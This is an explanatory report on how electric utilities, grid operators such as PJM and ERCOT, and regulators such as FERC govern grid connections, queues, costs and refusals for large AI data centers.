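# Electric Utilities and Grid Regulators as Gatekeepers of Power for AI Data Centers

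## How a data center gets electricity, and who decides

An AI data center is a building or campus full of the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Its owner can rarely get electricity without the agreement of several organizations, which together decide when the data center gets power and on what terms. A local utility, usually with a legal monopoly, delivers the power. In many regions, a separate grid operator runs the high-voltage network and checks that it can carry the extra demand. State and federal regulators approve the prices and the rules.

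Engineers measure power in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a customer drawing that much around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy a year. The biggest AI campuses now reach this scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. It puts Elon Musk's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

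Those figures leave out cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI, a research group, adds roughly a fifth for these at sites run by the largest cloud companies, so New Carlisle could need more than 1,200 MW at its peak. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, which is enough to change the order of the top three. Bigger sites are under construction, including Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

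Data centers still account for a modest share of the world's electricity demand. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, put their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its November 2026 outlook projects 1,000 TWh for 2030 and attributes about three quarters of the growth to AI facilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Grids are strained because data centers are concentrated in particular places. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data center capacity than the peak demand the local grids can now support, though the IEA does not expect all of it to be built.

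PJM Interconnection operates the grid in Northern Virginia and the rest of a 13-state region stretching from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast. PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the growth. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, relied on this forecast in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). PJM's record summer peak is 165 GW, set in 2006. In 2021, PJM expected summer peaks to rise by 0.3% a year over the following decade. By January 2026, it expected growth of 3.6% a year and a peak of about 222 GW in 2036, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*.

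These forecasts depend partly on what utilities tell PJM about customers who have asked for service, and some of those customers will never build. So for its latest forecast, PJM (2026) counted near-term projects only if they had a firm commitment, such as a construction agreement, and discounted later ones. The stricter count, together with new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy, lowered the expected summer peak for 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%. FERC noted a cut of 875 MW for 2030. PJM uses the forecast to decide how much generation to pay for and which lines to plan, so counting a data center that is never built can raise everyone else's costs.

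### One request for 500 MW

A developer that wants 500 MW for a campus in PJM's territory applies first to the local utility. It has little choice under federal rules, which allow only an "eligible customer" to request transmission service. An eligible customer can be a utility, a power marketer or, depending on state law, the data center itself, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains. The utility usually makes the request on the data center's behalf.

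A customer of this size connects to high-voltage transmission lines rather than neighborhood wires, so the transmission owner, often the utility itself or a sister company, acts next. The owner's engineers pick a substation, work out what equipment the site needs and estimate the cost. The industry calls the whole process of study, contract and construction *interconnection*, and the list of waiting requests a *queue*.

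PJM must decide whether the wider network can serve the new load (the industry's term for customer demand). A utility that already takes network service notifies PJM of the load and amends its agreement. Any other applicant files a transmission service request, and PJM determines whether it needs a system impact study, which can have up to three phases. Engineers check whether the network needs upgrades, meaning reinforcements to lines and substations that other customers also use. PJM must also secure *capacity*, which is generation committed to be available when demand is highest.

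In June 2026, FERC objected that PJM's rules contain no clear procedures for customers this big. It proposed to define a *large load* as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of 50 MW or more at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not located with a power plant. Thresholds elsewhere are mostly between 20 and 75 MW.

The state commission regulates retail electric service and has already approved the utility's tariff, the published schedule of rates and terms. The developer signs up under that tariff unless the utility negotiates a special contract and brings it to the commission, so the commission may never vote on the 500 MW request itself. If the campus needs a new power plant or line, state authorities also help decide whether and where the utility may build it. FERC approves the rules for PJM's studies and the rates through which transmission owners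 recover the cost of the upgrades, but it does not vote on the request.

After construction comes *energization*, when the site begins to receive power, often in stages as the campus fills. The grid works can take years longer to build than the data center. *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (Cappers, 2026), a Berkeley Lab briefing for Montana legislators, gives two to three years for a new data center and 3 to 11 years for the grid works it may require. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

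Who makes these decisions depends on the region. Much of the Southeast and the West has no regional grid operator, so the utility studies its own network. Texas has a grid operator, ERCOT, but its grid is almost entirely outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the Public Utility Commission of Texas approves the connection rules that FERC would oversee elsewhere.

### Federal and state authority

This division dates from the Federal Power Act of 1935, under which FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to buyers who will resell the power), while states regulate retail sales (sales to final users). According to JD Supra's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures*, FERC acknowledged in December 2025 that states also keep control of generator siting, the generation mix and transmission within a single state. When the utility buys power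 in PJM's market to serve the 500 MW campus, FERC regulates that purchase and the state commission regulates the resale to the campus, though the retail price includes transmission charges that FERC approved.

The division between federal and state authority is least clear at the physical connection between a data center and a transmission line. FERC has set rules for connecting power plants for more than twenty years, but it had no equivalent rules for customers. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the commission to consider a national rule for connecting loads above 20 MW, according to FERC's summary of the proposal. State regulators objected. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC then declined to claim any new jurisdiction over the connections themselves and relied on its settled authority over transmission tariffs.

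According to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), FERC claims exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission service for large loads, the studies that precede it, and the network upgrades and their costs. States still control the terms of retail sales, who may sell at retail, and the siting and construction of the project. FERC can therefore make PJM write a faster study process, but it cannot use that process to make a state approve a power plant. Even if a state commission supports a data center, the project may have to wait for an upgrade that PJM's engineers consider necessary.

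FERC changes the rules in two ways, which differ in who writes the new rule. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, the utility or grid operator proposes a new rate or rule, and FERC decides whether it is just and reasonable. The proposal need not be the best one available, and FERC cannot simply replace it with one it prefers. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, used section 205 to create a special class for large loads. Its rules, which FERC accepted in January 2026, require extra studies of each large load and equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect the site remotely.

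Under Section 206, FERC can act on a complaint or on its own motion, but it must find that an existing rate or rule is unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential before it can impose a replacement. To open a case, FERC can issue a *show-cause order*, which requires the grid operator to defend its rules or explain what changes would fix them. On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six of these orders, one to each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction. According to the law firm Linklaters, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, explained that this route was quicker than a national rulemaking. Swett left open the possibility of later action on utilities outside those six regions.

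In practice, a section 206 case often turns back into a section 205 filing. The June orders gave grid operators 60 days to answer but let them ask for up to 90 more to prepare their own proposals. PJM (2025) had already asked FERC, in comments on the Energy Secretary's proposal, to respect the outcome of PJM's negotiations with its members. The Vanguard USA reported that on November 16, 2026, PJM filed a plan to study new loads and new power plants together in a single 12-month process and asked FERC to rule within 120 days. PJM and its transmission owners therefore drafted the first proposed solution to the problem FERC had identified.

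### How a utility earns its money, and who else can pay

A utility with a monopoly cannot set its own prices, so regulators set them from its costs. Cappers describes the method as a series of questions. The commission first decides how much revenue the utility may collect in a year, then how much of that each class of customers should pay (households, shops, large industry), and then how to collect it from each customer. The annual total, called the revenue requirement, comes out roughly as

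revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × value of assets not yet paid off)

Shareholders' profit comes from the last term. An investor-owned utility passes its operating costs on to customers and earns a return on the capital it puts into plants, lines and substations. More construction means more profit, provided the commission agrees that the spending was prudent and the assets are "used and useful". Cappers writes that utilities "are eager to bring data centers to town". This profit motive gives them a reason to approve data centers that has nothing to do with AI, and makes them less likely to act as reluctant gatekeepers.

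Suppose the utility builds a 500 MW gas plant for the campus. Cappers gives a cost of $1 million to $3 million per MW for new generators, so the plant would cost at least $500 million. At that price, with a 40-year life and a 7% return, the utility needs $12.5 million for depreciation and $35 million for its return in the first year, or $47.5 million before fuel and taxes. If the campus takes all 500 MW, its rates can cover the whole sum. If it opens at 200 MW and pays in proportion, it contributes $19 million and leaves $28.5 million unpaid. The commission can then charge the data center anyway, if the contract allows it, spread the shortfall over other customers, or make the shareholders absorb it. Making shareholders absorb it is difficult if the commission judged the plant prudent when the utility proposed it. A shortfall also occurs if the campus closes early or its owner goes bankrupt.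 Large-load tariffs, which apply only to very large customers, exist mainly to prevent these shortfalls.

Other customers can also pay when the data center opens as planned. Network upgrades serve everyone in principle, so grid operators spread much of their cost across a zone or the whole region. Buckeye, which takes transmission service in PJM, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Buckeye has a reason to give a high figure, but the order of magnitude is plausible, since Cappers cites $11.8 billion of projects that PJM's board approved in early 2026 alone.

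PJM buys capacity at auction, and when demand rises against a fixed supply, the higher price applies to the capacity that serves every customer, old and new. S&P Global (2026) reports estimates that data center growth added $9.33 billion to consumers' costs in the auction for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor also named data centers as the main reason for tight supply and high prices there.

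Evidence that data centers raise prices is weaker elsewhere. The IEA's November outlook found no clear relationship so far between growth in data center capacity and rising electricity prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Where a system has spare plants and lines, a large new customer can lower everyone's bill by spreading their fixed costs over more sales. The IEA accepts that the effect reverses where supply is tight, as it is in PJM, so its finding probably does not conflict with the one for PJM.

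Federal and state regulators also divide the job of protecting customers from these costs. FERC guards against cost shifting among transmission customers, such as utilities and cooperatives, and leaves cost shifting among retail customers to the states. A strict state tariff can shield households served by a nearby utility but may do nothing for a cooperative two states away that shares the same transmission costs. That is why FERC's June orders call for agreements that require whoever takes transmission service for a large load to make a minimum payment, which the transmission owner credits against what other users owe.

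### Three tests of leverage

A body that controls electricity has leverage over AI developers if it can change what they do by delaying or refusing power, setting its price, or attaching conditions to it. Many bodies are involved in the 500 MW request, and three tests determine whether any of them has leverage.

A monopoly utility generally has a duty to serve customers in its territory on non-discriminatory terms, and neither PJM nor FERC may turn a project away because it dislikes the product. They can make the developer wait for a study or an upgrade, which may have the same effect as a refusal while the wait lasts. Their reasons must be ones that electricity law recognizes, chiefly reliability and cost, so a commissioner worried about what a company's models might do would struggle to act on that concern in a rate case.

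When a utility withholds power, the most obvious thing a developer loses is time. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026. Chips earn nothing without power. But the IEA also reports shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging. A developer whose chips will not arrive for another year loses little by waiting a year for a substation, so the utility has less leverage over that developer than the length of the queue suggests.

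Instead of connecting to the local grid, a developer can generate its own power on site or build somewhere else, though the IEA finds that most data centers still prefer a grid connection. How much moving helps depends on whom the developer wants to avoid. A campus that moves from Virginia to Ohio changes state commissions but stays inside PJM. If it moves to Texas, it also leaves PJM and FERC's transmission rules, and deals with ERCOT and the Texas commission instead.

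## Waiting for a grid connection: studies, queues and delay

A developer can file a request for grid power in days, but the engineering study takes months, and longer if the utility has to repeat it. Building the lines and substations identified in the study then takes years. In Texas, the transmission upgrades that a large load triggers take a reported median of 32.7 months, counted from the end of the studies and approvals.

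### From application to construction

The developer, or the utility on its behalf, first sends a request to the company that owns the nearby transmission lines. As late as June 2026, a company could join the Texas queue by filling out an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). SPP, by contrast, charges a nonrefundable $10,000 fee and requires a $100,000 deposit toward the main study, according to FERC's June order to PJM. The applicant pays $200,000 more if the site needs an electromagnetic transient study, which simulates how the site's electronics behave in the fractions of a second after a fault. The local transmission owner may ask for another $25,000. A 500 MW campus that will cost billions would therefore put down at most $335,000 at this stage.

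Engineers then run a power-flow study. They add the new customer to a computer model of the network and calculate the power flow on each line and the voltage at each substation. They repeat the calculation with one line or power plant removed at a time, because the grid has to keep working when one of them fails. Suppose two identical lines feed a substation, each able to carry 600 MW, and existing customers there use 300 MW. A 500 MW campus would bring the total to 800 MW. With both lines working, each would carry 400 MW, within its limit. If one line trips, the other has to carry all 800 MW and overloads. The utility can safely promise the campus only 300 MW until somebody builds a third line.

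Other studies cover short circuits and stability, which is the grid's ability to settle after a disturbance. Data centers complicate this because thousands of machines can start or stop at once. SPP does not let its largest new customers change their demand by more than 20 MW a minute, so a 500 MW campus would need at least 25 minutes to reach full power.

When the studies end, the developer gets a list of upgrades with an estimated cost and date. In PJM, a customer that requests transmission service directly pays the full cost of the minimum upgrades its request requires. If a data center instead buys power through its local utility, the utility studies the site as part of its own local planning and spreads the cost of the upgrades across its zone, and PJM checks only that the work does no harm elsewhere on the network. IFP, a think tank, calls the national picture a patchwork of inconsistent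 utility practices and reports that some AI data centers wait years even where power is available. The equivalent process for power plants went through a major reform in 2023.

In Texas, a developer will have 30 days to sign a contract once ERCOT publishes its study results, according to *ERCOT Approves Implementing New "Batch Zero Process" for Large Load Interconnections* (Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon, 2026). On November 5, 2026, staff of the Texas commission proposed a standard contract that would require the customer to pay the whole cost of its connection facilities and let ERCOT reassign the customer's transmission capacity in certain circumstances, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Developers may also have to guarantee the cost of new power plants. Utilities ask for letters of credit, deposits or promises to pay for power whether or not the customer uses it, according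 to *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Switch, a data center company, arranged a multibillion-dollar letter-of-credit facility in 2026 to back such obligations. In many cases, the utility faces no penalty if it delivers late.

Most of the wait is for construction. In an example from SemiAnalysis, a utility tells a developer it can supply 500 MW in 2027, then changes the date to 2029 because it cannot get the main power transformers or high-voltage circuit breakers any sooner. The transformers step the voltage down from the transmission lines. Some sites also need network upgrades far away, and a new line needs a route and permits before anyone can order steel for it.

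Estimates of the total wait vary widely because they measure different things. *Large Load Reform*, a review by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the wait at up to seven years in some regions, which is a worst case. The Texas median covers only construction. The Berkeley Lab briefing for Montana gives a range of 3 to 11 years, which covers grid works of every size. A developer that needs only a substation beside a strong line could wait less than any of these figures suggest.

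### Why queues overstate demand

By August 2026, requests in the Texas queue reportedly totaled more than 474 GW, up from 438 GW in June, with about 90% from data centers. The state's grid has never served much more than 90 GW at once. ERCOT designed its process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025 alone, according to KSAT's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas’ grid* (2026).

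Much of this demand will never exist. A request costs little and a place in the queue can be worth a lot, so someone who controls land near a substation can file a request with no tenant, financing or chips, and hope to sell the site to a company that has all three. Matthew Boms, who heads a Texas energy trade group, told Texas Public Radio that speculators were chasing a "gold rush". Serious developers also inflate the total. A developer that wants one 500 MW campus but doesn't know which utility will deliver first can apply in three places, which adds 1,500 MW to the queues. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that experts consider a substantial part of the Texas queue speculative or duplicated. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the Texas commission, said in June that a lot of the load "will not actually come here."

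Phantom projects do harm because planners cannot easily tell them from real ones. Engineers spend time on sites that nobody will build, and a utility that treated every request as real would build lines for them. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 gave a peak of 367,790 MW in 2032, about four times the current record, and ERCOT says the forecast is wrong.

The obvious remedy is to make a place in the queue cost more. AEP Ohio's pipeline shrank sharply when applicants had to commit money. FERC accepted SPP's study deposits partly because they would discourage speculation, though $335,000 seems a weak deterrent to anyone who expects to resell a site for millions. Texas chose to require evidence that a project is ready and to change how it studies the remaining projects.

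### One study at a time, or all at once

Under the old Texas method, the local transmission company studied each request separately and ERCOT then reviewed it. At the substation with 300 MW to spare, the 500 MW campus applies first and gets the 300 MW, with the rest to follow when the third line is ready. A 300 MW campus that applies a month later gets nothing until that line is built, and the engineers may have to design a bigger upgrade. If the first developer then gives up, the second study is wrong, because the second campus could have had its 300 MW from the start. The engineers must redo that study and the study for every project behind it in the queue.

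By the time a data center had finished its studies, newer requests had often made the results out of date. KSAT reported that the companies ERCOT consulted, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, generally agreed that this uncertainty created undue risk for projects already in line.

In a batch study, engineers model all the qualifying requests together, work out how much power the network can carry, and divide that capacity among them. ERCOT's first batch study, Batch Zero, covers sites of 75 MW or more. The Texas commission approved it on June 18, 2026, and the new rules took effect on July 11, according to ERCOT's *Implementation of the Batch Zero Process* (2026). ERCOT will tell each developer how much power it can have in each year of the study period. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, gave the example of a developer that asks for 500 MW in 2028, when the grid can reliably deliver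 only 100 MW. The developer would get 100 MW at first and the full 500 MW when a transmission upgrade is ready in 2030. Developers that agree to let ERCOT cut their power use, or that bring their own power plants, can use more power than their allotment.

ERCOT will decide which lines and substations to build only after developers have had their 30 days to sign contracts. It will base that decision on a second study covering only the projects that signed, so it will not plan transmission lines for speculators that drop out rather than sign.

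ERCOT sorted the requests in September, which gives a better idea of real demand than the raw queue. It conditionally put 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW in its top category, base load, which needs no further study and includes sites that already have power. Another 158 projects, totaling 127.9 GW, qualified for the study. ERCOT excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 GW, about three fifths of the megawatts it sorted. Some developers disputed their classification, and KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reported ERCOT's warning that the numbers would change. The projects it did not exclude still total about twice the Texas grid's record peak, so the test probably lets many weak projects through, and Texas probably also needs to build on a scale it has never attempted.

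A batch also puts every project in it on one timetable, so a delay affects them all. Excluded projects must wait for the next batch, and ERCOT expected to open applications for that only in summer 2027. A March 2026 draft set a deadline of January 29, 2027, for results, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed "Batch Zero" Process* (2026). The deadline later became April 9, and in August ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told regulators that ERCOT would miss that too.

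ERCOT gave up the April date because Governor Greg Abbott ordered it on August 3, 2026, to verify data center projects before advancing them. According to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), it announced the same day that it would not tell utilities how it had classified their projects. It also paused final approvals to energize data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT had planned to check leases, deeds and permits while the study ran, but now it had to finish the checks first. It also drew up a survey of roughly 130 questions for 461 data centers, about subjects including water, cooling, ownership and financial assistance. The governor used the queue to demand answers about water use and tax breaks, although neither would cause a site to fail a connection study.

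POWER's *Batch Zero* reported an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF, made two days after the order, that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers, nearly 20% of the US development pipeline, and cost projects up to $15 billion. The cost depends on how long the pause lasts. Public records and news coverage indicated that the pause was still in place on November 28. ERCOT is due to report by December 10, and the commission plans to discuss the reports on December 17. Before the audit, ERCOT had expected to publish the full construction plan in fall 2027. If upgrades then take the median 32.7 months, a project that needs one would get its full supply around mid-2030, and each month the audit adds to the study would delay that date by about a month.

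### The federal push for faster studies

To speed up studies, Energy Secretary Wright asked FERC in a directive of October 23, 2025, to consider whether grid operators could study a large customer within 60 days if it agreed to cut its use when asked. He also asked whether such customers should pay the full cost of their upgrades and perhaps get the money back over time. PJM replied that it would be "a significant development" if FERC stopped letting local utilities and transmission owners run the connection process, and urged FERC to weigh the pros and cons before ordering regional queues for loads. FERC collected more than 3,500 pages of comments. In April 2026 it promised to act by the end of June in a way that would be "quick, efficient, and legally durable", according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026).

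Its six show-cause orders of June 18 went to PJM, SPP, the Midcontinent operator MISO, California's CAISO, New York's NYISO and ISO New England. FERC listed five areas for reform in *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough* (2026), its summary of the orders:

- efficient application and study processes, including the use of alternative transmission technologies;
- open accounting of upgrade costs, so that other customers do not end up paying them;
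- rules for data centers beside power plants and for generation behind the meter;
- new transmission services for large customers that can reduce their use;
- studies of power plants that take account of a large customer next door.

FERC's order to PJM left out the rules for data centers beside power plants because FERC was already handling those rules in a separate case. FERC also gave each operator 30 days to explain how it would find enough generation for its new customers, who would gain little from faster studies without it.

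Majkut and colleagues at CSIS checked the six operators' existing rules against the five areas and judged that only 6 of the 30 combinations plausibly met FERC's standard. SPP came closest, but even it was unlikely to pass on every count. Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to produce them: "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," as quoted by Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*. But on August 14 FERC (2026) agreed to hold the PJM case for 90 days so that PJM could put its draft rules to an advisory vote of its members. Those who filed a proposal by November 16 no longer had to answer the order, and the case would stay on hold until FERC decided otherwise.

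PJM's proposal is the most ambitious of the six. PJM now studies new power plants in groups, in three phases, while local utilities study most new data centers in their own planning. The *Fast Energization Process* would study large loads and power plants together in a 12-month cycle. The two-line substation shows how a joint study can avoid construction as well as paperwork. Suppose a new 500 MW gas plant connects there at the same time as the 500 MW campus. If one line fails, the other has to bring in only 300 MW, because the plant covers the rest. If the plant fails, the two lines carry 400 MW each. Neither failure overloads a line, so the third line that engineers would have ordered after studying the campus alone is not needed.

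PJM would also set up a registry of how much power each existing large load uses now, and study any increase above that level, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Otherwise a campus could pass a study at 200 MW and grow to 500 MW without another study. The filing also includes new services for co-located load. PJM has asked for several of the changes to take effect on March 16, 2027, with others to follow.

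SPP already had a process in force, which FERC accepted in January 2026. It applies to "high-impact large loads", which SPP defines as new sites of 50 MW or more on lines above 69 kilovolts, or of 10 MW or more on lower-voltage lines. Such a site faces up to three studies beyond the usual ones, covering its delivery point, its physical connection and, where necessary, electromagnetic transients. SPP studies a power plant on a separate fast track if the plant will serve only that site and is no more than two substations away. It studies these plants one at a time, the approach Texas has just abandoned for loads. This can work when a plant serves only a nearby site, because the plant then changes little for the other projects in the queue.

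In November, SPP proposed requiring all of these load studies to consider grid-enhancing technologies, which get more capacity out of existing lines. Under the proposal, the region would also pay no more than $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less, toward upgrades at each new connection. The $25 million limit would apply to any site above 50 MW, so a 500 MW campus that needed $100 million of upgrades would be charged for $75 million of them, over as long as 40 years. The proposal gives developers a reason to look for sites where the grid is already strong, which would shorten their wait regardless of how long the studies take.

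The other filings differ by region. NYISO would write new procedures for sites of 50 MW or more, MISO split its changes among several filings, and CAISO would leave local utilities in charge. ISO New England would require customers that want firm service to bring new power supply. On December 1, comment periods were still open and FERC had not ruled on any of the November proposals. Approval is not certain, since by mid-October FERC had rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation, because the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

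Even if FERC approves everything, it will shorten only the study, which is the smaller part of the wait. If PJM took 12 months to study a campus and its upgrades took as long to build as the median in Texas, the whole process would last almost 45 months. Finishing the study overnight would still leave 33 months of construction. Studies could save more time by finding ways to avoid some construction, as the joint study of the gas plant and the campus does.

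### How far delay has held back building

Sources disagree about how widespread the delays are. According to headlines in 2026, half of that year's US data centers were running late. In June, Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who track the industry building by building, called headlines about delays "often overblown" and forecast a record build-out, with new US data center demand rising from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030.

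Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. BloombergNEF's estimate for Texas implies a national pipeline of about 250 GW, roughly twelve times what SemiAnalysis expected developers to add in 2026. A pipeline that big has to include many sites with no tenant and no financing, like the projects ERCOT excluded from its batch. Trackers that start from announced projects and opening dates probably exaggerate the delay, because developers can easily announce ambitious dates and then miss them. Counting buildings avoids this problem but may understate the delay, since it can miss projects that never broke ground because no utility would give them a connection date. SemiAnalysis also sells the models behind its forecasts, which gives it an interest in appearing to know better than the headlines.

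SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States adds barely 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on when demand peaks, and that has to serve factories and every other new customer as well as data centers. After accounting for peak demand and the reserves that operators must hold, the capacity left for new customers is already close to zero. SemiAnalysis expected it to turn negative by 2027, after which operators could not promise firm power to new data centers without dipping into their reserves. Sites can still open in 2026 if they secured their power some years ago, when there was more to spare, which seems likely. Developers who apply now will face a much tighter grid than those sites did.

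SemiAnalysis forecasts record construction despite grid delays, because it expects developers to generate their own power. It expects well over half of new US data centers from 2028 on to run on behind-the-meter power. If that is right, long queues affect where the electricity comes from and what it costs more than how much AI computing gets built. The forecast depends on developers obtaining enough engines, turbines and fuel cells, and on local authorities letting them run.

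The grid is also only one reason a data center can open late. The clearest case of grid delay is a site that is otherwise ready but cannot switch on. When the governor's audit began, Texas had 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that had passed every ERCOT check except the final approval to energize. Together they plan to reach 6.6 GW over about five years. If they grew evenly, that would be about 1.3 GW a year, or 6% of the new demand SemiAnalysis expected nationwide in 2026. The delay matters much more to the projects' owners than to the national total, and a political decision caused it, not a shortage of wires.

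Other delays are harder to attribute. A shortage of transformers and breakers can hold up either the utility's substation or the developer's own equipment, so one tracker may record the delay as a grid problem and another as a supply chain problem. Utilities and developers can also compete for the same electricians. Developers who give up because they cannot post a letter of credit have a financing problem, but may seem to have quit because of the queue. Late chip deliveries can also hide a delay in the grid connection.

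The two kinds of count can differ even for a single campus. Suppose its utility moves the connection date from 2027 to 2029, but the developer opens in 2027 anyway using on-site gas engines. The project would be two years late in the utility's queue, while satellite images would show it running in 2027 as planned.

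## Whether a utility or regulator may refuse a data center

An electric utility can seldom refuse a data center permanently, though it can delay one for years. In the United States, a utility has a *duty to serve* any customer in its territory who accepts its published terms. Governments can refuse more freely, and the longest-lasting refusals have been made or backed by a government or national regulator.

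### The duty to serve

Under English common law, an innkeeper or ferry owner had to take any traveler who could pay, because the traveler often had no alternative. American courts applied the same idea to railroads and later to gas and electric companies, and state legislatures wrote it into their utility laws. The Illinois statute requires a utility to provide "suitable facilities and service, without discrimination and without delay" to applicants who are reasonably entitled to them. A Texas utility must serve every consumer in the area its state certificate covers. In return, the state keeps competitors out and lets the utility recover its prudent costs.

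The duty to serve applies only to the local utility, within its territory. It does not apply to PJM, which has no retail customers, though FERC's rules require PJM to offer transmission service to the utilities that supply data centers. It also does not apply to owners of independent power plants, who can choose their buyers. At any given site, a developer can therefore usually insist on service from only one company, and has to resolve any dispute with that company or move.

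A utility can lawfully delay service to a data center when it lacks the physical capacity, or offer part of the power now and the rest later, such as 300 MW now if that is all a substation can spare. AEP Ohio's moratorium on new data centers, which began in 2023, was based on a shortage of transmission around Columbus. A utility may also delay a connection that would endanger supply to existing customers. In both cases it generally still has to plan the missing equipment, so these grounds justify delay better than refusal. It has a stronger case for refusing outright when the customer will not post the deposit, sign the contract or meet the technical standards.

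The law is less settled when the lines are adequate but the region is short of power plants. According to Energy Central (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that watches the market for abuses, filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could already make large new loads wait, or reject them, until it had enough lines and generation to serve them. FERC unanimously denied the complaint, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM's tariff was unjust or that PJM was breaking it, according to *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), a summary from New York's reliability council, NYSRC. But FERC also called the complaint procedurally inadequate and said it raised very important issues, so the ruling does not establish that PJM must connect everyone regardless of supply.

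### Refusing a customer because it builds AI

The Federal Power Act forbids utilities from giving any customer an "undue preference or advantage" in the services FERC regulates, and state laws contain similar bans for retail service. Utilities routinely charge households and factories different rates. A difference in treatment is undue when neither the cost nor the nature of the service justifies it.

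Suppose a 500 MW aluminum smelter and a 500 MW AI campus apply to the same utility for power from the same line. If the utility connects the smelter but refuses the campus because the utility's directors think advanced AI is dangerous, the campus can complain of undue discrimination. It would probably win, because the danger, even if real, has nothing to do with delivering electricity. The utility could ask the campus for more collateral if it had evidence that data centers were more likely to close before they had paid for their lines. Labeling a group of customers as risky may not be enough. In August 2024, FERC rejected a special rate that Basin, a power cooperative on the Great Plains, had designed for cryptocurrency miners and other large loads, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

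A utility cannot avoid the ban by studying AI companies last, because FERC's June orders also apply it to studies of large loads, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs Midcontinent Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff*.

Regulators can set rules specifically for data centers because of the way they use electricity. On July 22, 2026, a fault on one line in northern Virginia caused about 3,800 MW of data centers to drop off the grid, nearly 4% of PJM's load at the time. Earlier that month, the Texas commission had approved rules that require large computing sites to stay connected through such disturbances. If ERCOT judges that a site poses an imminent risk, it can order the site to disconnect until it complies, Utility Dive reported. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that the commission had no authority to impose these rules directly on retail customers, and commission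 staff disagreed. The rules apply equally to cryptocurrency mines and AI laboratories, because both can drop off the grid in the same way.

A government can go further by changing the utility's duty. In December 2022, British Columbia's government told the provincial utility, BC Hydro, to stop connecting new cryptocurrency miners for 18 months. Conifex Timber, a forestry company that wanted to run mining sites, challenged the order in court and lost. A refusal aimed at AI would probably need a similar act of government.

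### PowerHouse Hillwood and ComEd

Even a utility with a duty to serve has considerable power over a developer through the contracts it requires. PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture of two property companies, plans a $20 billion, 24-building campus in Joliet, Illinois, southwest of Chicago, that would draw 1.8 GW when complete. The city council approved its annexation agreement 8 to 1 in March 2026, and the developer planned to finish the first of four sections in 2028, according to Shaw Local's *Lawsuit challenges zoning, approval process for Joliet data center* (2026).

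That is 7.5% of the highest demand ever recorded by Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility for the Chicago area. ComEd's record is 24 GW, and 75 prospective customers had requested a total of 28 GW, according to pv magazine's *Illinois regulators launch investigation into consumer protection against data center costs* (2026). To protect its other customers and discourage speculators, ComEd began asking developers of sites of 50 MW or more to sign *transmission security agreements*. These commit a developer to pay for transmission service even if it delays or cancels its data center, and to post collateral for 10 years of those payments. ComEd's first eight agreements covered more than 6.5 GW, according to T&D World's *ComEd Announces New Transmission Security Agreements*.

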